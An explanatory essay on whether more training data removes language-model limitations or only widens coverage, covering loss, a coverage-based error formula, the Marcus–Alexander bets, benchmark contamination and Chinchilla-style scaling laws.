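# Can scaling training data remove the limitations of language models, or only make them less noticeable?

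## What would it mean for more data to remove a limitation?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. These models learn from training data, the text and other material that developers give them, and successive models have made fewer mistakes as this data has grown and improved.

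The dispute is over whether the extra data removed the weaknesses behind the mistakes, or whether they are all still there and people run into them less because more of what they ask now resembles something in the training data. The error rate goes down either way, so the two can look identical from the outside.

### How a model learns

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token of a huge corpus. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other text, and tried to exclude anything written by AI. In a middle stage, it then gave more weight to science, mathematics and code.

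Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. It includes imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets it apply the knowledge.

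Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token and make up some probabilities. After "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.10. After "I really", it gives "like" 0.25. After "I really like", it gives "chocolate" only 0.02. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these three numbers:

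(2.30 + 1.39 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.53

A model that assigned "chocolate" a probability of 0.08 and matched the first model on the other words would have a loss of 2.07. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate this loss to model size, data and computing power.

Raschka points out that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds that it still tracks perceived real-world performance remarkably well. The loss is also an average, so a model can lower it by getting a little better at common phrases while remaining very bad at something that comes up once in a million pages.

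### What "scaling" lumps together

In everyday talk about AI, scaling means building a bigger model with more computing power. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) accepts that this works but warns that the details are less obvious than people assume. One complication is that developers can change several factors and tend to change them together. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed such factors in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They include raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps producing gains as the rest grows.

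More data can add quantity or breadth. A million more web pages about football mostly add quantity, while a thousand worked solutions in a field with little coverage on the web add breadth. Other changes can improve a model's answers without adding text to its training corpus. A larger model can store more of what the corpus contains, and more reinforcement learning can make a model better at using what it has. A longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, can help it catch a mistake. A search tool can supply a fact that the model never learned.

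Rising scores do not by themselves show the effect of more data. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest score on the research group Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Most of that gap presumably comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Three kinds of limitation

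A limitation is a model's tendency to fail at a kind of task, whereas a mistake is a single failure. For example, a model that gets most long multiplications wrong has a limitation. Limitations have different causes, and training data affects each cause differently.

Sometimes a model lacks a fact. If no page in the training data gave the Thursday closing time of a small-town bakery, the model has nothing to draw on when asked for it. Adding a page with the hours fixes only that gap. If the model had made up a closing time, its tendency to make things up is a separate limitation that the new page doesn't remove.

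Sometimes a model learns a rule too narrowly. The Caesar cipher encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that "cat" shifted by three becomes "fdw". François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024) that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at a shift of nine. Anyone who knows the rule finds nine no harder than three. His claim was about the models of 2024, but it illustrates a kind of limitation in which a model can handle some cases of a procedure without having learned the procedure itself. More data might supply the missing cases one by one, or it might lead the model to learn the rule.

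A structural limit follows from the architecture or the training objective, and would survive unlimited data. The most likely everyday example is an assistant that a colleague corrects on Monday ("we put the date first on invoices") but that makes the same mistake on Tuesday. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless somebody saves it and shows it to the model again. Training the model on ten times as much data before release would not change that. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a June 2026 interview with an OpenAI researcher, lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, among the biggest unsolved problems in AI. Amodei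 is less concerned, because models already learn and adapt well from the contents of a long conversation.

### Two ways for the error rate to fall

Sort the tasks that a model meets into familiar ones, which closely resemble something in the training data, and unfamiliar ones, which do not. Call the share of familiar tasks *p*, the model's coverage. Then:

overall error = *p* × (error on familiar tasks) + (1 − *p*) × (error on unfamiliar tasks)

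Suppose a model fails on 2% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones, with coverage of 0.70. Its overall error rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 40%, or 13.4%. If the developer adds data that raises coverage to 0.95 without changing either error rate, the overall rate falls to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. Users see the number of mistakes fall by more than two thirds, although the model is no better at either kind of task.

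A quite different improvement gives the same headline figure:

| | Coverage | Error on familiar tasks | Error on unfamiliar tasks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 2% | 40% | 13.4% |
| Wider coverage | 95% | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Better at unfamiliar tasks | 70% | 2% | 8.3% | 3.9% |

More data has reduced a limitation when the error on unfamiliar tasks falls. If only the coverage, *p*, rises, the data has just made the limitation less noticeable. At 70% coverage, halving the error on unfamiliar tasks from 40% to 20% would lower the overall error by six points. At 95% coverage, the same improvement would lower it by only one point. As coverage grows, the average score therefore becomes weaker evidence for or against a reduction in the limitation.

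The formula can be misleading because the set of unfamiliar tasks changes as coverage grows. If new data covers the easier unfamiliar tasks first, the remaining ones are harder, and the error on them can rise even though the model hasn't become worse at any task. A fair comparison needs a fixed set of tasks that stays unfamiliar to both models, which is hard to arrange.

The formula also shows where Amodei and Chollet disagree. Amodei's claim is about the error on unfamiliar tasks. He told Patel that Anthropic gathers broad data so that a model will generalize, not to expose it to every skill. He recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas it had never seen and watching it continue the pattern, which amounted to a crude linear regression. Chollet, whose claim is about *p*, holds that more knowledge and more stored solution patterns raise a model's skill and widen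 the range of jobs it can do without changing its ability to handle novelty.

Both patterns are possible, and small experiments show that coverage alone can produce high scores. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) re-examines neural networks that learned artificial languages from 10 or 100 example strings. For one of the more complex languages, nearly 96% of the million test samples were "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set. A network that had memorized its examples would look as if it had mastered the grammar. The overlap between training and test also grew with the training set, which is a small-scale example of *p* rising with data.

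*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to track what characters in a story believe. Accuracy on the kinds of test used in training kept rising, while accuracy on other tests of the same ability stagnated or fell. Because the experiments covered only small models and reinforcement learning, they don't settle what training on trillions of varied tokens does to a large model.

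### What counts as familiar

So far the formula has treated familiarity as a yes-or-no matter. It is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the ruler.

How much of a test counts as familiar from the training data depends on how familiarity is measured. By vocabulary, nearly all of it can be familiar. In one of the training runs in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the training data contained 99.99% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the model still got about 30% of the questions wrong. By a geometric measure, almost nothing is familiar. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) treated each data point as a point in space and tested whether new ones fall inside the smallest convex shape that encloses the training set. For points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions,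 that becomes likely only with more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, or some 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. In their tests on images, new pictures almost always fell outside, yet image classifiers handle such pictures well. Because this measure puts *p* near zero for every working system, it can't help distinguish between them.

Useful measures of novelty fall somewhere between these extremes, and they give different results. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that 83% of the sentences one older model generated had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. But when measured by pairs of adjacent words, the same kind of output was less original than human writing. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) instead estimates familiarity from the model's internal activity.

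The choice affects anyone trying to measure *p*. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded twins of test questions. They counted a training item as a twin if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one twin, as did 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers' usual filters look mostly for matching text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the twins. A tester who relied on such a filter would mistake wider coverage for progress on unfamiliar tasks.

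Training on reworded test questions can also raise scores on questions the model hasn't seen. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the half they had held back. Scores on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at around 28%, but this is only weak evidence that the gain was limited to MuSR, because 28% is close to guessing. With the Python exercises, however, scores on a related programming test rose from 55% to 67%.

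It is therefore better to think of error as a curve that rises with distance from the training data. The two error rates roughly summarize this curve. Extra coverage moves tasks closer to the training data, where error is lower, whereas reducing a limitation lowers the error at a given distance.

### If coverage came close to complete

Patel objected to Chollet by asking why, if a model's training covers everything, it should matter how the model would do on something else. The example model supports this objection, because at 99% coverage its overall error is 2.4% and only 0.4 points of that come from unfamiliar tasks. A developer would gain more by working on the familiar ones. Experience at OpenAI also seems to support Patel. In the Transcript Desk interview, Dubois says the company's own staff became able to trust the models with a significant part of their work in about December 2025,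 and describes this as crossing a threshold of reliability. Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid, but add that perfect coverage may still not be equivalent in practice to real generalization.

Chollet also conceded that memorization can automate almost anything if the tasks come from a fixed distribution, but he replied that the world keeps changing. Coverage is how well a model fits the tasks people bring to it at a given date, so a new tax law or a new version of a programming library lowers *p* even if the model stays the same.

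How much the remaining unfamiliar tasks matter depends on how much mistakes on them cost. Suppose a mistake costs $1 to fix on a familiar task and $100 on an unfamiliar one. At 95% coverage, a thousand tasks produce about 19 mistakes on familiar tasks, which cost $19 to fix, and 20 on unfamiliar ones, which cost $2,000. Longer jobs are also more likely to include an unfamiliar step. If each step of a 50-step job independently has a 99% chance of being familiar, the chance that at least one is unfamiliar is about 40%. In research, the unfamiliar step is often the main reason for doing the job.

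Whether more data removes a limitation or only makes it less noticeable matters for forecasts, even where it makes no difference to current performance. If progress comes from covering more cases in training, models will improve in fields where developers can get data and stall in others. The newsletter Signal to Noise gave a possible example in early 2026. On a set of chess puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 12%, a newer Claude Opus model scored 10% five months later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 49%. The newsletter attributes the scores to the domains each developer chooses for post-training, which fits the numbers but is hard to confirm from outside the companies.

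In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) moved his forecast of superintelligence from most of a decade away to 2030 at the latest, partly because AI had advanced so fast in fields where a computer can check the answer. Expecting the same progress in AI research assumes either that models have become better at unfamiliar work or that developers can cover AI research in training the way they covered mathematics.

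## What did the two sides predict in 2022, and what happened?

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly debated whether making models bigger and training them on more data would fix the failures that were then easy to find. Both made predictions, some of them specific enough to check.

### The retested prompts

The argument went back to January 2020, when Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had completed badly. GPT-2 gave the total as five in a prompt where someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that training on masses of text had so far failed despite having every advantage. GPT-3 came out later that year, and Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis soon found failures in it too. For example, GPT-3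 wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice accidentally poured into it.

In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. The model now answered that there were three trophies, that the person from Hamburg spoke German, and that the thirsty person took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with a stained suit. The model still sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit, but it now added that this was not normal court attire.

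OpenAI could have added Marcus's examples to the training data by hand, so Alexander also tried a new but similar example for each of the GPT-2 prompts. He reports that OpenAI hadn't cheated, but he doesn't give scores for the new examples. The check is good evidence against the crudest kind of contamination, where the test questions are in the training data. It is weaker evidence against better coverage as an explanation, because a larger corpus contains more everyday text about counting and about which languages people speak where.

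Alexander expected the next, larger models to stop making the particular errors that critics were publishing, but he said this wouldn't prove Marcus wrong about what the models lacked.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), agreed that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He attributed the gain mainly to larger collections of data about how people use words, and saw no sign that the models had acquired the working model of the world he thought they lacked. He expected the next model to fail too, though it might take three paragraphs to make it fail instead of one. In terms of the formula for overall error, Marcus was saying that coverage had risen and that the error on unfamiliar tasks had hardly changed.

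Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could see improvements but not new errors. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model with an even chance of getting each question right would pass about half of the questions it had previously failed, without having improved at all. When Davis looked at the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a more modest gain. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old failures, but it also got some questions wrong that the older version had got right.

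Marcus then offered a bet on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He predicted that if it had basically the same architecture with more data, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, given unrestricted access. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find such failures.

He was wise to decline the bet, but they would have learned little from it anyway. Suppose Marcus and Davis could try 200 prompts in a day. They would find about 80 failures to publish if the model failed on 40% of the prompts, and still about ten if it failed on 5%. Marcus could plausibly have claimed victory in either case, even though the second model would be far better at unfamiliar tasks.

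Alexander responded with his own forecasts, two of which showed a real disagreement with Marcus. Both concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* (2022), Marcus gave a 90% chance that AGI would require a paradigm shift, compared with Alexander's 60%. He gave an 80% chance that it would require symbol manipulation, the use of explicit rules and stored propositions, compared with Alexander's 34%. Nobody can settle either question before AGI arrives, and perhaps not even then. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if developers made the language model one component of a larger system with, for example, a readable and writable memory for propositions. Some coding agents arguably fit that description already. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026),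 Marcus argues that the big AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while still saying in public that scaling will be enough.

### The image bet

Alexander's other bet, for $100 against a commenter called Vitor, had a set date and a judge. It was about image generators, which have to work out from a written prompt where each object goes and which properties it has. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, often included all the objects but mixed up their relations. For example, it put lipstick on an astronaut instead of on a fox. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of this. Vitor thought the failure showed the lack of an internal model of the world.

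On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, with Alexander choosing which one that was:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
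- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Robots could replace people in the images, since some generators refused to draw humans.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander (2022) declared victory in September 2022 because he judged that Google's Imagen had got three of the five scenes right. Readers objected, and evaluators for the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only the picture of the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

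| Date | Image generator | Alexander's score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | none |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | none | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern confirmed the win |

The outside score for January 2024 comes from Surge AI, and the one for December 2024 from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports the final result, which GPT-4o achieved on its first try at each prompt.

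Alexander won the bet, but it took longer than he expected in 2022, when he thought such problems would go away with a few months of research. Others were overconfident too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, but the answer was no.

The terms were generous to Alexander, since even a very unreliable generator could have won. A generator that gets each scene right only 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts at a scene, and about a 94% chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the bet required.

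In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that five scenes showed mastery of compositionality, the ability to put a whole together correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, and a developer could have trained on them or on variants of them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

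Marcus took the contrast between GPT-4o's results on the public prompts and on his own as a sign that its ability was fragile. But his prompts were harder as well as newer, and either difference could explain the failures. Two other results suggest that difficulty was a large part of the reason. Marcus also asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a new scene about as complicated as the public prompts, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper and a key-carrying raven on its shoulder. Nearly all of that came from the public prompts, and GPT-4o still got it wrong. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. A handful of pictures can't settle the question, but a limit on how many relations the generator could handle at once explains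 them better than memorized prompts do.

Image models have since exceeded that limit. In 2022 Marcus wrote about the difference between an astronaut riding a horse and a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026) posted a picture in April, made by ChatGPT Images 2.0, of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle chased by a police car.

### Did the goalposts move?

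In 2022, Alexander described a cycle in which a critic shows that a model fails at some trivial task and says the task needs real intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly less trivial one. By 2025 he was writing a mock obituary for the critics' last set of tests of real intelligence.

In 2022, Marcus denied that he had moved the goalposts. He said his standards were the ones he and Davis had set in *Rebooting AI*, a book that went to press before they had heard of GPT-2, and that only the examples had changed. At least one of his tests has stayed the same since then. In June 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10", just like GPT-3 but bigger, could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. The same test is first on the list in a bet he made in December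 2024.

Marcus's critics have a better case over the "wall". In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall*. Three years later he presented it as a correct forecast that scaling alone would "eventually" hit a wall, or at least bring much smaller gains. *Gary the Bear Doubles Down* (2025) fairly criticizes the change from "is hitting" to "eventually", since the later version doesn't say when the wall should appear.

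Dismissing the examples once models pass them also creates a problem. Marcus offered the Hamburg prompt as evidence that GPT-2 didn't understand what it wrote. If failing it counts against a model, passing it should count at least a little in the model's favor. Marcus could reply that more data explains the pass without any understanding, but then a gap in the data could equally have explained the original failure, which was therefore never good evidence of a missing world model.

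In 2025 Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling training data alone would not solve hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or reasoning. At the end of that year, just after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he declared himself vindicated in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (2025). He had predicted that models would still have trouble with facts, reasoning, unusual cases and generalization even with more data, and now prominent researchers were voicing doubts too. He also cited surveys in which most companies saw little return on AI. Researchers' opinions and companies' returns don't measure how extra data affects a limitation, so the essay is stronger evidence that opinion had shifted than that Marcus was right.

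The word "pure" also makes the claim hard to test, because by then the leading models had changed in other ways. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* points out that reasoning models do much better on the kinds of task Marcus cites because they can check their own work, yet they are still language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Marcus can therefore be right to call the reinforcement learning a new ingredient even though his critics are right to call the result a language model.

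### The bet on 2027

Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and got no reply. He and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa advertised a larger stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022).

He did find a taker in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* (2024), list ten tasks. An AI would have to:

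1. follow a new film, including when to laugh, and answer questions about it
2. do the same for new novels
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
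7. write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. A panel of judges decides the outcome and may allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

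In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged at the end of that year that AI could perhaps manage the reading-comprehension task but not any four of the ten. That assessment is a year old, and the systems of 2026 are much stronger. The bet has more than a year left. The judges may have to decide how much human help to allow, since Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, credits that proof to months of collaboration with an exceptional mathematician.

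This bet tests novelty better than the image bet did, because the films, novels and games have to be new to the AI. But it is no better at isolating the effect of data. Brundage could win because of reinforcement learning, search tools or a special-purpose proof checker. Marcus could win even if AI does everything on the list that an ordinary adult can do, as long as no AI writes a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

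### What a bet would need

Alexander predicted that particular errors would go away, and Marcus predicted that he would find new ones. These predictions were compatible, and both came true. The open disagreement is over how often models fail on new prompts of a given difficulty, and whether more data alone can lower that rate.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of data, because none of them changed the data alone. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, and the newer version of GPT-3 also had some reinforcement learning. The image bet used the best generator of the day, however its developer had built it. Surge AI described Alexander's view as a claim about more data and computing power, but Alexander credited "simple scaling and normal progress", and "normal progress" could include almost any kind of improvement.

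A more useful bet would compare two models with the same architecture, size and post-training but different amounts of pretraining data. Once both models were finished, someone outside the dispute would write several hundred new prompts, each matched to a published prompt with the same number of objects and relations. Both models would get one attempt at every prompt. Suppose the model with less data failed on 40% of both the published and the new prompts. Marcus would win if the model with more data failed on 2% of the published prompts but still on about 40% of the new ones. Alexander would win if its failure rate on the new prompts fell to 5%.

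Marcus (2023) came close to such a claim in *Math is hard*, where he wrote that language models don't truly understand multiplication no matter how much data they train on. Multiplication is a good subject for a bet because anyone can generate endless new problems, check the answers and set the difficulty by the number of digits. Marcus discussed MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records, and dismissed 70% accuracy as hopeless for multiplication. But no score can settle whether a model "truly understands" multiplication. He could have made a forecast that could be proved wrong, such as that a model like this would never reach 99% accuracy on new eight-digit problems.

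Outsiders can run a comparison like this on small models but not on the leading ones, because the companies keep their training data and methods secret. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had released a large batch of mathematical results without disclosing the training, the architecture or the failure rate, so nobody could tell how far the ability extended beyond mathematics. This secrecy also makes it hard for Alexander's side to show that scale produced the results.

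## Why does prediction improve smoothly as data grows?

In the experiments behind scaling laws, researchers train many models, varying model size and the amount of training data separately, and measure each model's loss on text it hasn't seen. The loss falls along a smooth curve as the data grows. A model that learned only one case at a time could produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't by itself show that models are steadily acquiring general rules.

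### The formula

The most common scaling law is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five values to their results. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

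The formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and people usually call it the Chinchilla law after the model they trained. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, give the original exponents as about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that this fit disagreed with the DeepMind team's own two other methods of estimation. They reconstructed the data and fitted the formula again. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* gives the corrected version:

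*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.8172, 0.0815 and 0.0752, which add up to a loss of 1.9739. Ten times as much data would lower the last term to 0.0324. Unlimited data would remove that term and lower the total to 1.8987, a drop of less than 4%. Because the loss is an average, a small drop can include a large improvement on a rare kind of text.

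Halving the data term takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data, which is about 12 times as much if *b* is 0.28 and about 6.5 times if *b* is 0.37. Each further halving takes the same multiple. A developer who starts with one trillion tokens and the corrected exponent of 0.37 needs 6.5 trillion for the first halving, 42 trillion for the second and 275 trillion for the third. With the original exponent of 0.28, the third would take about 1,700 trillion, roughly six times as much.

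### How far to trust the fit

The effects of data and model size are hard to separate when researchers always increase both together. Many studies follow the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger also gets ten times as much data. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the two terms then shrink at almost the same rate, and very different values of *A* and *B* fit the results equally well. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and found that fits using more varied combinations of size and data made better predictions in 97.3% of comparisons. They also checked 24 published designs, and 13 failed their test for separating the two effects, though most of these missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. A formula can therefore predict the loss of the next model in a series quite well but give a poor estimate of how much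 of the gain came from data.

Developers mostly use the formula to plan training. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as mainly about how to divide scarce computing power between model size and data. Errors in fitting the formula can be expensive. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) found that one of the most popular fitting methods recommends models that are too small. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the error corresponds to 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

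The standard formula also assumes that data is plentiful and that the model reads it once, as Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws*. Developers who run short of new text and repeat what they have need a different formula. The formula in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated passes as tokens seen but adds a penalty for overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training text and predicts new text less well as a result.

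A more basic restriction is that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of data, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out. As the corpus grows, the mixture of text in it has to stay the same, and so does the mixture used for testing. The smooth curve therefore shows the effect of adding more text of a familiar kind, not how well a model will do on tasks that are rare or absent in that mixture.

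### How coverage alone produces the curve

In natural text, a few things come up constantly and very many only rarely. Word frequencies are the best-known case. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long tail of this kind is enough to produce a power law. The paper divides what a model has to learn into separate "patterns", which could be facts, phrases or skills, and assumes that learning one doesn't help with another.

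1. Rank the patterns from the most common to the rarest. Pattern *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ = *k*^(−α)/*Z* of all cases, where α is greater than 1 and *Z* is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 1.5, the hundredth pattern is 1,000 times rarer than the first.
2. Draw *D* training cases at random. The chance that pattern *k* never appears is (1 − *p*ₖ)^*D*, or roughly *e*^(−*D* × *p*ₖ). A pattern that should appear ten times on average is almost certain to be in the data. One that should appear 0.1 times on average has about a 90% chance of being absent.
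3. The boundary between seen and unseen patterns therefore lies near the point where *D* × *p*ₖ = 1. Solving for the rank gives a boundary at about (*D*/*Z*)^(1/α).
4. Suppose the model gets every seen pattern right and every unseen one wrong. Its error is then the combined share of all the patterns beyond the boundary. For a boundary at rank *K*, that share shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−(α−1)). Putting in the boundary from step 3 gives an error proportional to *D*^(−(α−1)/α).

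With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as much data:

| Training cases | Approximate rank of the boundary | Share of new cases with an unseen pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 | 9.4% |
| 8,000 | 211 | 4.7% |
| 64,000 | 844 | 2.4% |

A heavier tail makes progress much slower. With α = 1.1, the exponent is only 1/11, so halving the error takes 2¹¹ (about 2,000) times as much data. To match the data exponents of the Chinchilla law, α would have to be about 1.4 for the original fit and 1.6 for the corrected one.

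The model in this derivation may need several examples to learn a pattern. If it needs ten, reaching the same boundary takes about ten times as much data, but the exponent stays the same, so each further halving still takes eight times as much data.

The overall error, in the last column of the table, is 1 − *p*, where *p* is coverage, because the error is fixed at 0% on familiar tasks and 100% on unfamiliar ones. Neither rate improves, yet the overall error falls along a perfect power law. A lookup table with enough storage would follow the same curve, so the smoothness of a real model's loss curve isn't evidence that the model has learned general rules.

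It isn't evidence that the model has failed to learn them either. Zou and colleagues tested their formula on an artificial classification task with 1,000 possible tokens, varied the heaviness of the tail, and got curves that closely matched the predictions. They conclude that covering a long-tailed distribution inevitably produces the data scaling law. But they built the task out of separate patterns. Step 2 of their derivation also treats the chance that a pattern is absent from the data as the model's remaining error on it, which assumes that the model can't generalize from one pattern to another. The derivation therefore can't settle whether models generalize in this way, which is the main point in dispute.

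Other mechanisms also produce power laws. Some theorists treat each piece of text as a point on a surface with many dimensions. As data grows, a new point lies closer to points in the training data, so the model can fill the gaps more accurately. In this theory, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, and no list of separate patterns is required. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces slow power-law progress during training to the loss function and the way models turn scores into probabilities. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* adds that a model has to store many more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the resulting loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width. Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, which makes it even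 harder to infer from the curve what a model has learned.

### What if a pattern is a rule?

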